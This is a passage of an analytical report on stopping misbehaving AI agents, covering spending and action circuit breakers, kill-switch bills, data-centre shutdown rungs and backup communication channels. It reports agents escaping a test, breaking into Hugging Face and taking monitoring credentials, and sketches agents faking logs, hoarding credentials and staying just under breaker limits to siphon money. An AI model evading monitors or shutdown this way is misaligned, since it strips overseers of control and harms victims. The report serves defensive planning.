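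These cases are still weak evidence of a magnet effect. When a market reaches a limit, investors usually already have strong reasons to sell, and Chinese investors were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed about 12 per cent down, only one percentage point from its second limit, but by then it was too late in the day for that limit to halt trading. A convincing test would need to compare equally bad days with limits at different distances. The magnet effect is a good reason to keep first pauses short and to set the limit for any longer halt well beyond the first, but the evidence does not justify giving up circuit breakers.

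### What to measure in AI agents

Prices summarise what thousands of traders are doing. Nothing does this for AI agents, so a company that deploys them would have to combine several cruder measures.

| Quantity | Fault it could catch | Harm it could miss | Harmless reason for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Agents placing the same order repeatedly | Theft of data, which costs almost nothing | A seasonal sale |
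| Rate of actions | An agent stuck in a loop | One destructive command | A large batch of routine work |
| New accounts or permissions | An agent extending its own access | Misuse of access it already has | A new project |
| Outbound connections | An agent leaving a closed test | Damage inside the company | A software update |

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacking agents averaged only about 25 actions each over four and a half days, so a limit on each agent's speed might have caught only the busiest ones. A limit on their combined activity would have had a better chance of working, as with the fast traders of 2010.

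Limits on connections and permissions look even more promising, because a limit can be very strict without causing many false halts if normal activity is close to zero. In a closed test, OpenAI could have set the limits for outside connections and new administrator accounts at zero, provided that the breaker could detect the unintended routes the agents used.

The E-mini pause suggests a way to halt agents without losing their work. Agents could go on preparing payments, messages or commands, but a gateway would hold these until someone had checked them. The gateway belongs at the last point before an action takes effect, which is where the SEC wanted Knight to have a check. Stopping an agent mid-task can be more dangerous than holding its actions, for example if it has deleted old records but not yet saved the new ones.

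Some harm takes only one action, such as publishing a secret file. Rate limits cannot prevent this, so such actions need approval beforehand.

### Choosing a limit

Suppose a shop's AI agents issue refunds, which normally total €5,000 in any ten minutes. A breaker holds all further refunds if the total for the last ten minutes passes a limit. Each false halt costs €1,000 in staff time and annoyed customers. About once a year, a fault makes the agents issue an extra €10,000 a minute in wrong refunds, and without a breaker, staff would need 45 minutes to stop the agents.

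Normal refunds take up €5,000 of the limit, so the loss before a halt is the limit minus €5,000. The shop can estimate how many false halts each limit would cause by checking how often past busy periods would have crossed it. These numbers are invented.

| Limit per ten minutes | Time until the fault causes a halt | Loss from the fault | False halts a year | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
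| €10,000 | 30 seconds | €5,000 | 400 | €405,000 |
| €25,000 | 2 minutes | €20,000 | 20 | €40,000 |
| €100,000 | 9.5 minutes | €95,000 | 1 | €96,000 |
| No breaker | 45 minutes (staff) | €450,000 | 0 | €450,000 |

The strictest limit stops the fault fastest but costs almost as much as having no breaker, because it interrupts the shop more than once a day. Of the three limits, €25,000 is the best. If the fault came only once in ten years, the €100,000 limit would be cheaper than the €25,000 one, with an average yearly cost of €10,500 instead of €22,000. The strictest limit would then cost about €400,000 a year to prevent an average yearly loss of €45,000.

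Staff would also learn to work around a breaker that stops them every day, perhaps by raising the limit or approving held refunds without reading them. The shop can reduce this danger by holding only some refunds at first, such as those above €200, and stopping the rest only if the total keeps rising.

### An agent that stays below the limit

This calculation assumes that the fault does not adapt to the breaker. An agent that knew about the €25,000 limit and was trying to move money out could keep the total at €24,000. It would then issue €19,000 in wrong refunds every ten minutes, or over €2.7 million a day, without triggering a halt.

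A second limit over a longer period helps. Normal refunds come to €720,000 a day, so a limit of €800,000 over any 24 hours would stop this agent after about 42 minutes. By staying under both limits, it could still take almost €80,000 a day, about 3 per cent of what it could under the first limit alone. Adding limits on other quantities would reduce the amount further, but each one adds false halts.

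Keeping the limits secret, or varying them at random, would make them harder to evade. But exchanges publish their limits so that traders can plan, and honest customers of an AI service also want to plan. Secrecy also may not last against agents that can read a company's stored credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A breaker therefore has to run on systems the agents cannot reach, with its own credentials, or a capable agent may be able to switch it off.

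An agent can also split its activity among many accounts, each below the limit, or use several companies' services. No single company's breaker would then measure the total.

### Halting across several companies

A halt on one exchange can send traders to another. The single-stock rule avoids this by applying to every venue where the stock trades, including broker-run venues. Two central data processors calculate the price bands from all reported trades and send the same bands to every venue.

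AI companies have no such shared system. Suppose a developer's breaker blocks a customer's agent for probing other companies' websites. The customer's software may be set to switch to a second developer's model whenever the first stops responding. The second model would then receive the same instructions and credentials, and the probing would continue.

For this reason, a shared halt should apply to the agent's task and credentials even if the agent switches models. The companies that issued the credentials, such as banks and software services, could refuse to accept them. They would need to learn of the halt within minutes and to trust the company that reported it, because a false report could shut down a competitor's business.

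Competition also discourages a company from halting alone, since customers may leave for a rival with looser limits. A common rule would remove that disadvantage but could stop many companies' agents at once. Power lines that disconnected automatically to avoid damage helped spread the blackout of August 2003, and automatic disconnections contributed to the Iberian blackout of April 2025. If every hospital's AI system paused on the same signal, patients could be harmed even if each breaker worked as designed. Essential services would need higher limits than an online shop, or a substitute that does not depend on the same signal.

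## Deciding who may order a shutdown, and making the order work

Automatic limits cannot cover every danger, so someone must also be able to order a shutdown. A shutdown can fail because nobody has the authority to order it, or because the order goes to someone who can't carry it out. Grid operators solved the first problem long ago. In an emergency they may cut off millions of customers without asking a court, a minister or the customers.

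### Load shedding in Texas

In February 2021, extreme cold froze power stations and gas wells in Texas just as people turned up their heating. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, ran short of electricity. A shortage lowers the frequency of the current, and if the frequency stays low for too long, power stations disconnect and make the shortage worse.

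*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), a joint report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, describes how close the grid came to collapse. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of load shedding. More power stations failed, and the frequency, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4. After nine minutes below that level, power stations supplying about 17,000 megawatts would have begun to disconnect automatically. ERCOT ordered more cuts, 10,500 megawatts in about 40 minutes, and the frequency returned above 59.4 after 4 minutes 23 seconds. Later that day the cuts peaked at about 20,000 megawatts, roughly a quarter of what demand would otherwise have been.

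ERCOT could act this fast because it already had the authority. Its operators order a cut of a certain number of megawatts, and each utility must provide a fixed share but chooses which circuits to disconnect. Nobody has to argue during the emergency about whether the order is lawful or who should bear the cut.

Operators must also be willing to use their authority. After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force recommended that operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines be protected from lawsuits and retaliation. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, was immune from lawsuits over the 2021 winter storm. Legal immunity did not prevent political blame, and ERCOT's board had already dismissed its chief executive about two weeks after the power cuts ended.

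At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Utilities normally rotate power cuts so that a neighbourhood loses power for perhaps half an hour. This time they had to cut so much power that many could not rotate the cuts, and some customers had no power for days.

The difficulty arose partly because utilities avoid cutting circuits that supply hospitals and other critical customers, and reserve others for automatic cuts. Suppose a utility must cut 25 per cent of its load but cannot touch circuits that carry 60 per cent of it. If it rotates the cuts evenly among the circuits carrying the remaining 40 per cent, each must be off for 15 hours a day, and exempting more circuits would make those outages longer.

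The utilities also cut power to some gas wells and processing plants, because few of their owners had registered them as critical. Power stations were already short of fuel, mostly because of the cold, and these emergency cuts reduced their gas supply further.

### Who holds each switch

There are many kinds of kill switch for an AI system (any means of rapidly stopping or restricting it), and different companies hold them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts them by level, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. At each level, whoever has technical control of the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

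Measures at each level can also be narrow or broad. A network company can block one internet address or cut the connections among many. A data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures usually cause more disruption to people not involved in the incident.

The right shutdown measure depends on the kind of incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can block the criminal's account or IP address. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its deployer's knowledge, companies may have to coordinate several broad measures at once to stop it.

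CSET's researchers list questions that someone must answer before giving an order: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion of July 2026, neither the company nor the authorities knew where the intrusion had come from, so even an official with unlimited power to shut down AI systems would not have known which company to send the order to.

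### Brown University's six rungs

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, covers measures US authorities could take against AI systems that have escaped their operators' control. It arranges these measures as a ladder, with the higher rungs generally less precise and more costly.

| Rung | Action | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
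|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system and detect trouble | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
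| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force others to cut the facility's network connections | Companies that carry its traffic or house its equipment | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

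The first two rungs have already shown weaknesses. In tests, agents have acquired credentials their operators did not know about, and some signs suggest that agents may be able to evade monitoring.

Colgan and colleagues also imagine a case in which the first three rungs fail together. A mid-sized company licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring finds nothing. It also creates so many credentials that nobody has a complete list to revoke. The developer cannot shut the agent down, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted model or the computers running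 it.

In this case the data centre operator acts next. It can disconnect the company's equipment within minutes of a convincing call, but if it refuses, the authorities need a court order.

The rungs are ordered by disruption and precision, and responders need not wait for one to fail before preparing the next. While the developer looks for its model, government lawyers can draft a court application and network companies can identify the connections they would have to cut. This preparation wastes little effort if the developer succeeds and saves hours if it doesn't.

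### Why cutting the electricity is slow

The United States has no quick way to disconnect one data centre, even though ERCOT could cut off millions of people in minutes. Load shedding exists to protect the grid, and an operator may use it when electricity is short. An AI agent stealing data from hospitals doesn't affect the electricity supply, so an operator couldn't use load shedding to stop it.

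Electricity law has no procedure for immediately disconnecting an industrial site whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. Someone must also find the right building first. Running a model takes far fewer computers than training it, so there are many more places to look, and most are smaller and less conspicuous than the data centres used for training.

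Even a lawful and well-aimed power cut may not stop a data centre's computers, because data centres have backup power. It kept them running in two recent events that disconnected them from the grid. The US government relies on this. In July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave and leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, an emergency order let a power distributor direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). The government can therefore quickly take data centres off the grid, but only because doing so does not stop their computers.

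To stop a site with generators, someone would also have to turn them off or block fuel deliveries. Anyone who can get into the building to turn off the generators can usually reach the servers too. In a shared data centre, disconnecting only the relevant servers would do less damage to other customers than cutting the power.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop. They think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on computers that the authorities have located, when no company can or will stop it. In a much worse emergency, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. If the system can move to new computers faster than the authorities can find it and order a shutdown, cutting the power would probably fail whatever the law allowed.

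### Copies that the developer cannot stop

Most of the proposed switches belong to the developer, so they don't work on copies of a model running elsewhere. Other people may have the model's weights because the developer published or licensed them, or because someone stole them.

Others can also stop a copy of the AI without the developer's help. The owner of the computers it runs on can shut them down, the internet provider can disconnect them, and the electricity supplier can cut their power, but each needs to know where the copy is running. Victims can revoke any stolen credentials they know about without knowing its location.

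A shutdown can fail if it misses a single copy of an AI agent, because that copy may be able to start new ones. Suppose an agent runs at 20 sites, and the authorities have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it at each, independently of the others. They then have only a 12 per cent chance of stopping all 20 (0.9^20). With a 99 per cent chance at each site, that rises to 82 per cent. An order that must reach every site is therefore harder to carry out than an order to one developer.

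Governments could require data centres to know their customers and answer emergency calls, which would make it easier to shut down an AI running on rented computers. These rules would help less with a small model on someone's own machines, though such a model is likely to be less capable.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already blocked access to AI models once, without a law designed for the purpose. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let the model find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them.

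The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic made the models available again.

The episode showed that a government can get a model withdrawn if the developer runs it and complies, but that an order can't be carried out more precisely than the company's controls allow. The government meant to cut off foreigners, but American customers lost access too, including any using the models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

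Export law was a poor fit because it controls who may receive a technology, while the danger was what the model could do for anyone who got past its safeguards, including Americans. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because it had no better one (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But in June neither model was resisting a shutdown or running on computers unknown to Anthropic, so the episode is no evidence that the same approach would stop an escaped agent.

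### Shutdown powers under discussion

Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop a model.

California published its own recommendations on 18 November, including that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites agents that had worked, alone and together, to defeat AI companies' security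 measures. Newsom then appointed four experts to advise on the recommendations.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that sets a higher barrier. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft |
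|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident", such as loss of control, hiding from a monitor, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials | A court, at the government's request |
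| Speed | No waiting period before an order | Immediate shutdown | Depends on the court |
| Court review | Afterwards | For legislators to decide | Beforehand |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | For legislators to decide | — |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July | Needs legislation | Leaked in October, under revision |

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act (apparently S. 5417). The Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block such a request by objecting, so the outcome is poor evidence of how the Senate would vote. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators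 were also working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Such a federal law could cancel California's power before anyone used it. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company has called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Bills in Congress also have little time left, because any not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

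Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work for real shutdown authority. The state's plan calls for several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down.

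But a power that applies when a company refuses to act covers only part of the problem. Colgan and colleagues give three other reasons the lower rungs might fail: the developer may be unable to stop the system, the system may have taken over the tools for stopping it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A legal order can overcome refusal and settle a disagreement, but it cannot restore control that a company has already lost.

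### How far the House bill would reach

The House bill might not have allowed a shutdown order in either the Hugging Face intrusion or the June export controls case, although its sponsors say it addresses the problems behind both.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test legally ended when the agents left the closed environment, but OpenAI could argue that it was still under way. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, which may explain why the definition doesn't address such a case. Legislators could fix this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

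The June case is harder to fit under the bill. Researchers had found a way for people to misuse a model, but the model had not caused mass harm, pursued a goal of its own or hidden anything from a monitor. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, which might have made a narrower response possible. But the Secretary could not have ordered that response based on the researchers' report alone, because an order requires a covered incident to have occurred.

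Other parts of the bill are very broad. Its definition of loss of control covers any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, this could include an AI sales agent that pursues the wrong target. The main limit is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, which leaves much to one official's judgement.

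The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI systems in question and offer them to others. In the case imagined at Brown, the mid-sized company running the agent would probably fall below this threshold. The data centre operator could cut the power, but it would not normally be covered just because it rented out space. The developer might be above the threshold, but the Secretary would then have authority only over a company that could not control the agent. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

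Whether the fine would persuade a company depends on the company's size. A fine of $20 million a day would quickly ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that takes in $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, might find the fine cheaper than turning off its main product. The Secretary can impose the fine only after a hearing, but the Attorney General could also take the company to court.

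The government may also learn of an incident too late. The bill gives companies 15 days to report one, while California's experts recommend 48 hours for most safety incidents and 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. If the harm doubled every day, it would grow more than 32,000-fold (2^15) in 15 days.

### Acting before a court has ruled

Under the House bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

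The main argument for acting first is that many shutdowns can be reversed, while much of the harm they prevent is permanent. The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and records so it can restart the model if the order turns out to be wrong, but nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records.

Waiting for a court, like waiting for an investigation, costs more the faster the harm grows. Suppose a court needs 48 hours to rule, and officials are wrong in one case out of four. A mistaken shutdown costs €20 million a day, while a justified one costs the same whenever it starts. The harm so far is €5 million, and in a real incident it doubles every 12 hours. If officials wait for the court, a real incident grows to €80 million, adding €75 million in harm. Three cases in four are real, so the expected cost of waiting is about €56 million. If officials act first and the court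 ends a mistaken shutdown after 48 hours, that mistake costs €40 million. One case in four is a mistake, so the expected cost of acting first is €10 million.

The result reverses if the harm grows by only €1 million a day. Waiting then costs an expected €1.5 million, and officials should go to court first. The result also reverses when the harm grows quickly but review takes too long. A mistaken 30-day shutdown would cost €600 million, which makes the expected cost €150 million. Officials who may act before a hearing should therefore face one within days. The House bill sets no deadline for the appeals court and no expiry date for orders.

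Anthropic's draft would protect companies from hasty orders, but its test may be hard to meet early in an incident, when the evidence is weakest. Anthropic also has an obvious interest, since the government blocked its models in June. Its proposal would be more practical if a judge were on duty at all hours and could grant a temporary order on limited evidence, followed by a full hearing.

### Mistakes, abuse and dependence

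Officials acting in good faith could still misread a harmless test as an escape, or be misled by someone who wants a competitor shut down. A wrong order from California could turn off a model for customers around the world, who have no vote there and no part in its courts.

A government could also use the power as a threat. A company that fears a shutdown might change its model's answers on a political subject or hand over customers' data, and the public would never see an order. The House bill requires the Secretary to report each order to Congress with the reasons for it, which would help expose a false emergency but not a private threat. Another weakness is that the official who gives an order judges the first appeal against it.

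The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch itself would be the danger. An attacker who gained control of a switch could turn off systems that a country depended on. This danger is greatest if one government office can operate the switch remotely and directly. Under the House bill, the Secretary sends an order and the company carries it out, so an attacker would have to deceive the company's staff or break into its controls. Developers that can stop their own models will have those controls with or without the bill.

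Of the objections to shutdown orders, the Texas power failure most strongly supports the one about lost services. Utilities there cut power to gas plants that supplied the power stations, and a government could similarly shut down a model that hospitals or security teams were using to deal with the same emergency. Hugging Face could keep investigating in July because it had a model on its own computers. A company that relied on the model being shut down would lose its defences during the emergency.

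The House bill would require officials to consider this risk, and the measures it lists include moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may be good enough for a hospital that uses AI to summarise notes, but it helps only if the hospital has already connected it and it does not have the same fault.

Governments could instead exempt essential customers from a shutdown, much as utilities spare circuits that supply hospitals. They would need to draw up the list in advance, since the Texas gas companies that hadn't registered as critical users lost power. But an agent with a hospital's stolen credentials could keep working through the hospital's exempt account. It would be safer to exempt only the functions the hospital needs and to issue it new credentials before shutting down the rest of the service.

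Companies should also be free to act before they receive an order. Like a grid operator, a developer that stops its model to prevent harm may face lawsuits from customers who lost the service. The House bill doesn't protect developers from these lawsuits and treats good faith only as a reason for a smaller fine. Legislators could protect companies that stop a model on reasonable evidence and under a published plan, while leaving them liable for any negligence that made the shutdown necessary.

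## Staying in contact when the network itself has failed

An order to shut something down has to reach the people who will carry it out, and they need a way to report back. Most organisations send these messages over the same network that runs the rest of their business. On 27 June 2017, the malicious program NotPetya disabled the network of the Danish shipping group Maersk. Staff who saw the danger wanted to tell colleagues around the world to unplug their computers, but had lost most of their ways of reaching them.

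### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, the standard program for filing taxes in Ukraine. The journalist Andy Greenberg explained on the podcast Darknet Diaries that attackers had taken over the server that sent out M.E.Doc's updates, so companies that used the program received NotPetya. It then copied itself from computer to computer without human help. It exploited a known flaw in Windows and collected passwords from infected computers, which let it log in to others whose owners had fixed the flaw. Finally, it scrambled each computer's files beyond recovery.

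NotPetya took down one large Ukrainian bank's whole network in 45 seconds, according to *Cyberattack* (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019), a business-school case study based on published sources. Multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, so the worm crossed borders within hours. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025) reports that it reached at least 65 countries. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, said it reached about 7,000 companies (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations*, 2017).

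An administrator at Ukraine's health ministry disconnected its network early in the day and probably saved it from serious damage. Many other organisations disconnected theirs only after most of their computers had failed.

### Maersk's first hours

Maersk carried roughly a sixth of the world's container freight. Its head of technology, Adam Banks, later said that NotPetya infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, and stopped only because it had no machines left to infect (Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*). The day before, an administrator with very broad access had logged on to the server that ran M.E.Doc, and NotPetya stole that administrator's credentials first. Banks guesses that it would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if nobody had held such broad access permanently.

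Wesley and colleagues write that staff in London, where Maersk had its computer support, took nearly 30 minutes to realise what was happening. Then they began shouting to everyone to unplug their machines. The infection had finished spreading more than 20 minutes earlier, but unplugging a computer could still save its files if NotPetya had not yet scrambled them.

Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, said most of the damage happened within an hour, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Shutting down the whole network took more than two hours, mainly because email, messaging and telephones had failed. In a 2025 talk, Banks remembered the shutdown taking six to eight hours, Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports. Either way, the instruction to shut down reached many offices too late. When staff checked the 3,492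 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight were working.

Maersk's desk telephones ran over its computer network. Powell said NotPetya knocked them out, but Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview*, citing Wired, says the emergency shutdown did. If Wired is right, Maersk cut off its own telephones while trying to contain the worm. A backup channel therefore has to keep working through both an attack and any shutdown used to contain it.

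Email failed too, and staff lost access to the address book. Skou told the Financial Times that managers ended up using WhatsApp on their private phones, and that he had "no intuitive idea on how to move forward" (The Register's *NotPetya ransomware attack cost us $300m* (2017)). But staff could not look up many of the private numbers, because they were in the personnel database. Banks had an assistant write telephone numbers on a sheet of paper, and sent a few analysts to a nearby café to find out whether Maersk was the intended target.

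Maersk employees set up WhatsApp groups within minutes, Powell said in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. These groups could include only people whose numbers the members had, so improvising may not be enough. The hours Maersk took to shut down its network are a better measure of how quickly it could reach everyone.

People outside the company had even less information. At Maersk's terminal in Port Elizabeth, New Jersey, more than 800 trucks queued for over a mile, and some waited six hours. One driver received an incomprehensible email about the attack from a Gmail account, with no word on when the port would reopen.

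### The surviving copy

Maersk ran its recovery from an emergency centre in London and booked every hotel in the area, though many staff slept in the office. The consultancy Deloitte says its joint team with Maersk grew to more than 130 people, who worked in shifts around the clock.

The most serious loss was Active Directory, the record of users and computers that determines who may log in to what. Maersk had copies on about 150 servers, and any one of them could restore the others. This protected the company against a broken server but not against a worm that reached all the connected copies at once. The emergency centre had to use private email accounts and phone numbers to ask each site whether its copy had survived.

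Only one of Maersk's domain controllers had survived NotPetya. Wesley and colleagues say it was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware could reach it. Sending its data over the slow local connection would have taken days and might have infected the server. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so the plan was for an employee to carry the hard drive to Nigeria and hand it to a colleague who could take it to London. Banks and Powell both say the server was in Lagos, Nigeria, perhaps because the handover took place in Nigeria. All of these accounts agree that a power cut saved the data. Banks estimates that having this copy shortened the recovery by up to four weeks.

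Maersk also had backups of its data, but the index to them was on an infected server. As with the phone numbers in the personnel database, the information existed, but staff needed the failed system to find it.

Maersk also had difficulty sending clean software to its offices around the world. It planned to use USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Instead, it used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to send the files to those firms' local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. Responders can pass on orders by telephone, but to rebuild a network they also need a separate way to move large files.

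Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe (ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). In August 2017, Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* forecast a cost of $200 million to $300 million. *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) reports that the company raised the low end of that range to $250 million in November. Banks later estimated the cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue, so the company's own people disagree on the total.

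The ships fared much better than the offices. Maersk (2017) told investors that it kept full control of its vessels throughout. Most were not connected to the network during the attack, and their crews already had procedures for working independently.

### WannaCry and the question of who was in charge

Unlike Maersk, a single company whose head of technology could order a shutdown, England's health service consists of many separate organisations. When the WannaCry worm struck on Friday 12 May 2017, it was unclear which of them should lead. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the Department of Health had a plan that assigned roles but had not tested it locally. Hospitals and other local bodies reported the attack to various organisations, including the local police. The attack began in the morning, but NHS England, which oversees the service, did not declare a major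 incident until 4 p.m. or take over as the single coordinator until 6:45 p.m.

During the WannaCry attack, many local health bodies could not exchange emails with national ones, which was how they usually received central advice. WannaCry had infected some local bodies, and others had switched off their email as a precaution. The health service's technology body later confirmed that WannaCry had not spread through NHSmail, the service's email system, but hospitals could not have known this on the morning of the attack.

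Another national body telephoned the hospitals' chief executives, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. Hospitals and national bodies told the auditors that WhatsApp had worked well. It was probably most useful among people who already knew one another. But a hospital that could call several national bodies still needed to know whose instructions to follow.

### What an out-of-band channel needs

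An out-of-band channel is a way to communicate that does not depend on the systems being attacked or shut down. WhatsApp qualified in 2017 because people used personal accounts on personal phones. Maersk now bases part of its contingency planning on such tools. A company that does this can accidentally make the channel depend on its own systems, for example by requiring staff to log in to the messaging service with their company account.

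The contact list should be on paper and kept up to date. If 2 per cent of the entries go out of date each month, more than a fifth are wrong after a year (1 − 0.98^12). The list should give each person's role and deputy, so that anyone holding it knows who can order a shutdown and who can carry it out.

The channel also needs enough capacity. Maersk has 574 offices, according to The Daily Swig. One person making three-minute calls would need almost 29 hours to reach them all. The table compares this with two telephone trees, in which each office that gets the message passes it on. It is based on an assumed 95 per cent chance of each call getting through.

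| Method | Time to reach the last office | Chance that the message reaches an office at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| One person calls everyone | 29 hours | 95% |
| Each office calls up to 2 others | About 50 minutes | About 65% |
| Each office calls up to 10 others | About 75 minutes | 86% |

The tree with ten calls per office is slightly slower but more reliable, because the message passes through fewer people. A messaging group is faster than either if everyone is already in it. Staff can then phone only the offices that have not replied.

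People should also use the channel regularly, even if only for a monthly roll call. Otherwise they forget the access code or let the satellite phone's battery run down, and nobody notices until an emergency.

Every channel depends on something, so the choice comes down to which dependencies a company can accept.

| Channel | What it depends on | How a company can make it fail along with its own network | Best use |
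|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone bridge (a number people dial to join a shared call) | Telephone and conferencing companies | Keeping the access code in an online calendar, or giving staff only internet phones | Decisions among a small group |
| Satellite phone | A charged handset, a clear view of the sky, the satellite operator | Storing the phone numbers online | A site that has lost its local networks |
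| Separate messaging accounts | Mobile or home internet, the messaging company and its cloud provider | Requiring a company login | One instruction to hundreds of people |
| Radio | Handsets, batteries and, over longer distances, relay stations | Connecting the relay stations through the office network | People in one port, hospital or data centre |

A messaging group and a telephone bridge are enough for most offices. But if people use both on the same mobile phones, a long power cut that shuts down the local mobile masts would disable both. A data centre or hospital that must keep working through a power cut therefore also needs radios or a satellite phone.

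### When an AI agent can read the messages

At Maersk, email and telephones failed, so staff obviously needed another way to communicate. An AI agent that has broken into a company's systems might leave the email working and read it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that had detected them. An agent with credentials for the responders' chat could learn which account they planned to block next and create another before they blocked it.

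Responders should therefore move to a separate channel as soon as they suspect that an agent has stolen credentials, even if the usual channels seem to work. They also need to keep AI assistants out of the new channel. An assistant that summarises chats or takes notes in meetings may run on the model they are trying to stop, and may save its notes where the agent can read them.

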